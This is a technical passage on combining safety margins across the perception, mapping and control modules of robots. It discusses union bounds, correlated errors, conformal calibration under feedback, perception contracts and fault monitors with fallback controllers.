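Suppose the state estimator, the map and the value function each fail in at most 1% of runs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most 3%, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures were independent, the bound would drop only to 2.97%. If all three always failed in the same runs, it would be 1%.

Adding the percentages is meaningful only if they are shares of the same thing. Dixit and colleagues' 15% is a share of rooms, Lin, Peng and Bansal's 1% is a share of states, and Kim and Kim's 10% is a share of map cells.

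At κ = 3, Paudel and Borquez's bound on the risk at each instant is up to 1.1%. The sum of these bounds over a run reaches 100% after about 90 instants, or nine seconds for a filter that runs ten times a second. After that, the pointwise bound alone gives no information about the risk over the whole run.

To keep the total risk over 100 instants below 1%, the engineer can allow 0.01% at each, which requires κ = 4.3. For 10,000 instants, κ must be about 5.3. The margin grows slowly because, in a Gaussian distribution, the probability of an error falls quickly as its size increases. But the calculation for 10,000 instants relies on the probability of one-in-a-million errors, and few engineers have enough data to check that their estimator's errors are that rare.

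### Errors with a common source

Pose errors and map errors are related because the mapping software uses the estimated pose to decide where to put a wall. Let σₚ and σₘ be the standard deviations of the errors in the robot's position and in the wall's position, and ρ their correlation. The error in the distance between them has variance

σₚ² + σₘ² − 2ρσₚσₘ.

Suppose the errors in the robot's estimated position and the wall's mapped position each have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the robot has only just mapped the wall, the two errors may be identical and cancel when the distance between them is calculated. If the errors are unrelated, the distance has a standard deviation of 0.14 m, and if they are exactly opposite, 0.2 m.

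The correlation can change during a run. When a robot recognises a place it has visited before, its software can correct the accumulated drift, which is called loop closure. If the software corrects the robot's position but not the wall's, an error that used to cancel now appears in full in the distance between them. Agrawal and colleagues leave to future work how to certify lost space in the map again after a loop closure.

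One cause can also break several limits at once. In a corridor with smooth white walls, a camera-based odometry system has few features to track, and a stereo camera may fail to detect the walls. If such failures always coincide, fewer runs go wrong in total than if they happened separately, but in those runs no module has any margin left to compensate for the others.

### When the filter changes its own calibration data

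Adding a conformal margin changes how the robot moves, as the enlarged boxes did in the work of Dixit and colleagues, so the errors may be larger than they were in the calibration runs.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. A quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. According to the engineer's model, ẋ = u, but the true motion is

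ẋ = −(1 + x)u,

so every command has the opposite effect. The original controller always applies u = −0.3, which in fact raises x, and all its runs are safe. In 90% of these runs, which last two seconds, the model error never exceeds 1.34. A CBF filter with this margin applies a command of at least 0.84 to push x up. This pushes x down instead, and it falls below zero within 0.75 s in every run. The stronger command has also raised the model error to more than 2.5, almost twice the margin.

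Any calibrated filter has the same circular problem as the example with reversed controls, even though few engineers would use such a model. The margin affects how the robot moves, which in turn affects the errors the engineer uses to calculate the margin.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' solution is to recalibrate repeatedly. After a series of runs with the margin r_old, they find the value q that covers the required share of the new errors. They then choose the smallest new margin r that satisfies

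r ≥ q + L|r − r_old|,

where L limits how much the largest error in a run can change per unit change in the margin. Suppose the old margin is 0.50, q is 0.40 and L is 0.3. Using 0.40 directly would ignore the effect of the change itself, so the rule gives 0.42. With high confidence in the calibration data, the new margin then covers the required share of whole runs.

The test used a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, where the margin was supposed to cover the errors in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated only once covered them in 66.8% of runs, recalibration without the extra term in 87.2%, and the full method in 99.8%. The robot stayed safe in every run with all three, so the experiment shows that a coverage guarantee can fail, but not that the full method prevented any collisions. The method needs new runs after each change, and the calculated L grows exponentially with the length of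 a run. The method also assumes that the robot's state is known exactly.

Dixit and colleagues avoid the circular problem by calibrating on the worst position. When they calibrated on average positions instead, the misdetection rate exceeded the permitted rate at every level they tried.

Other agents may react to the margin too. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a margin that stays valid after surrounding agents adapt to it, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) corrects for the shift that results when several agents update their margins. The surroundings can also change for reasons unrelated to the filter. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) use a generative model of the environment and widen the margin to account for that model's errors. They tested this method in simulation. Another approach gives more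 weight to old data that resemble the new conditions. But as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, this requires comparing the old and new probability distributions, which is difficult for high-dimensional data.

### Contracts between perception and control

Assume-guarantee contracts are one way to check that modules are compatible. Each module guarantees certain outputs as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions, and the engineer checks that the other modules' guarantees satisfy those assumptions.

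*Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) combines perception and control guarantees for a car that follows another. The perception contract limits the measurement noise and allows a delay of at most one time step. The control contract requires a slightly larger gap than the car needs, to allow for perception errors. Linear programs then check that the two contracts together guarantee the gap the car needs.

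A tool called *Pacti* (2023) works in the other direction and calculates what the perception module must achieve. For example, if the braking robot needs 2 m to stop and its controller brakes at a measured distance of 2.5 m, the perception module must not overstate the distance by 0.5 m or more. In *Pacti*'s own example, a car's detector sometimes misses pedestrians at a crossing, so the car can meet its safety requirement only with a certain probability.

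For a neural network, a perception contract lists the outputs M(x) that the network may produce in each true state x. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the network's actual output always lies in M(x).
- Correctness: whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its command keeps the robot in the safe set.

Together, correctness and conformance keep the robot in the safe set indefinitely. Engineers can prove correctness from the model of the robot, but in practice they test conformance on data, because it depends on how the network responds to every possible image. Researchers have applied perception contracts to tasks such as camera-based landing (*Refining Perception Contracts*, 2023).

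Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract while the car is driving. The true state is unknown then, so a second network reverses the contract by estimating which states could have produced the current output. The controller acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. This works only if a command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. The braking robot meets this condition, since its riskiest state combines the shortest distance with the highest speed. The robot in front of the post does not, because stepping left is safe only on one side of the post.

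The simulations covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller for a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with the perception networks, all of them in bad weather. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened those drives by an average of 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state was outside the estimated set at some point, which violates conformance.

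On separate test data, 91.2% of outputs conformed. At that rate, if violations were independent, only one drive in ten would have no violations in 25 outputs. Many violations must therefore be harmless, but the theorem does not cover drives with violations.

The results also depended heavily on the controller. With the same roads, weather and networks, the correction worked in all 15 unsafe cases for one of the three controllers but in only six for another. A perception system may therefore be good enough for one controller but not for another.

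### Monitors that trigger a fallback

When a contract cannot cover every error, a monitor can watch for violations and switch the robot to a fallback. It has to detect errors small enough to matter. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, compare a car's list of detected objects with a grid of LiDAR readings and check that the objects move in a physically plausible way. The smallest position error that the grid is certain to reveal is

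√2 × (cell size + safety margin),

plus an allowance for the uncertain outline of the object. With 20 cm cells and a 10 cm margin, this is at least 0.42 m. The braking budget allows 0.30 m, so an error of 0.35 m could use up more than its share without triggering an alarm. Buerkle and colleagues designed the monitor for larger errors, of about 1 m in position or 3 m/s in speed, and they leave the response to the planner.

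*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) proves a guarantee for the monitor, the controller and the fallback together. At each step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback uses only measurements that stay reliable if the perception network fails, such as the speed from wheel encoders. It ends in a state that the robot can hold without the network. Both plans start with the same command, so if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the robot can carry out the rest of the fallback.

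The monitor has to raise the alarm no later than the moment when the estimation error first exceeds its limit. Calibration therefore needs only one data point from each run with a fault, and the correlation between successive images doesn't matter. With N recorded faults, the robot stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D.

δ is the miss rate the engineer accepts. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of faults during calibration and during operation, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two. A D of 5% lowers the guarantee by five percentage points. D is zero if the surroundings have the same distribution as during calibration and the engineers recorded the calibration runs with the same controller, using the true error to trigger the fallback. This removes the circularity. If conditions have changed,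 there is no general way to calculate D precisely.

Sinha and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's network had been trained on images taken on clear mornings, but the weather could worsen during a run. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and evaluated it on 900. At every setting, the monitor missed fewer faults than the bound allowed. At a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the runs that the monitor interrupted would otherwise have ended in failure.

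A permitted risk of 10% requires at least ten recorded faults, and 1% requires at least 100. After an alarm, the robot cannot return to normal operation. The guarantee also depends on a fallback that works without the perception network, and this requirement can restrict normal operation. In another simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had a plan to land on the far side without its camera.

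### Hard bounds or probabilities

The main argument for hard bounds is that they combine reliably. The braking budget is valid for every path the robot takes, so it doesn't matter that the filter changes the path. But the budget assumes that the robot is moving faster than it thinks and is closer to the wall than it thinks, while the map shrinks at the maximum rate. Its three margins (0.42 m for speed, 0.30 m for position and 0.11 m for the map) add up to 0.83 m. If they were three standard deviations of independent Gaussian errors, the combined margin would be

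√(0.42² + 0.30² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.53 m,

and the robot could brake 30 cm later. Hard bounds also offer no protection once an error exceeds them, and no bound on distance covers a chair that the detector misses completely.

Probabilities can account for missed chairs, and engineers can estimate those probabilities from data. But the 30 cm saving depends on errors in the map and the state estimate being independent, which is doubtful when both use the same odometry. The estimated probabilities also apply only to conditions like those in the data.

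Hard bounds are therefore the better choice for quantities with a physical limit, such as braking force, while detection failures need a probability. An engineer can combine the two by estimating the share of runs in which all the hard bounds hold at once. To do this, the engineer finds the largest ratio of actual error to allowance across the modules in each run. The bounds all hold in the runs where this ratio is at most 1. This method requires no assumption about how the errors are related, but the engineer must record the runs with the filter switched on.

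An experiment could test whether the smaller margin is justified. A robot would drive repeatedly through rooms with surveyed walls while external cameras recorded its true position. It would use the 0.83 m margin in half of the runs and the 0.53 m margin in the other half, with everything else unchanged. Some rooms would be bright with textured walls, and others would be dim with smooth walls, which would disturb the odometry and the map together. If the smaller margin kept the failure rate within the 1% design limit even in the dim rooms, the larger one would be larger than necessary. If the smaller margin exceeded that limit only in the dim rooms, the assumption of independence would be the likely cause. With 300 runs in each condition, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a failure rate of 3% instead of 1%.
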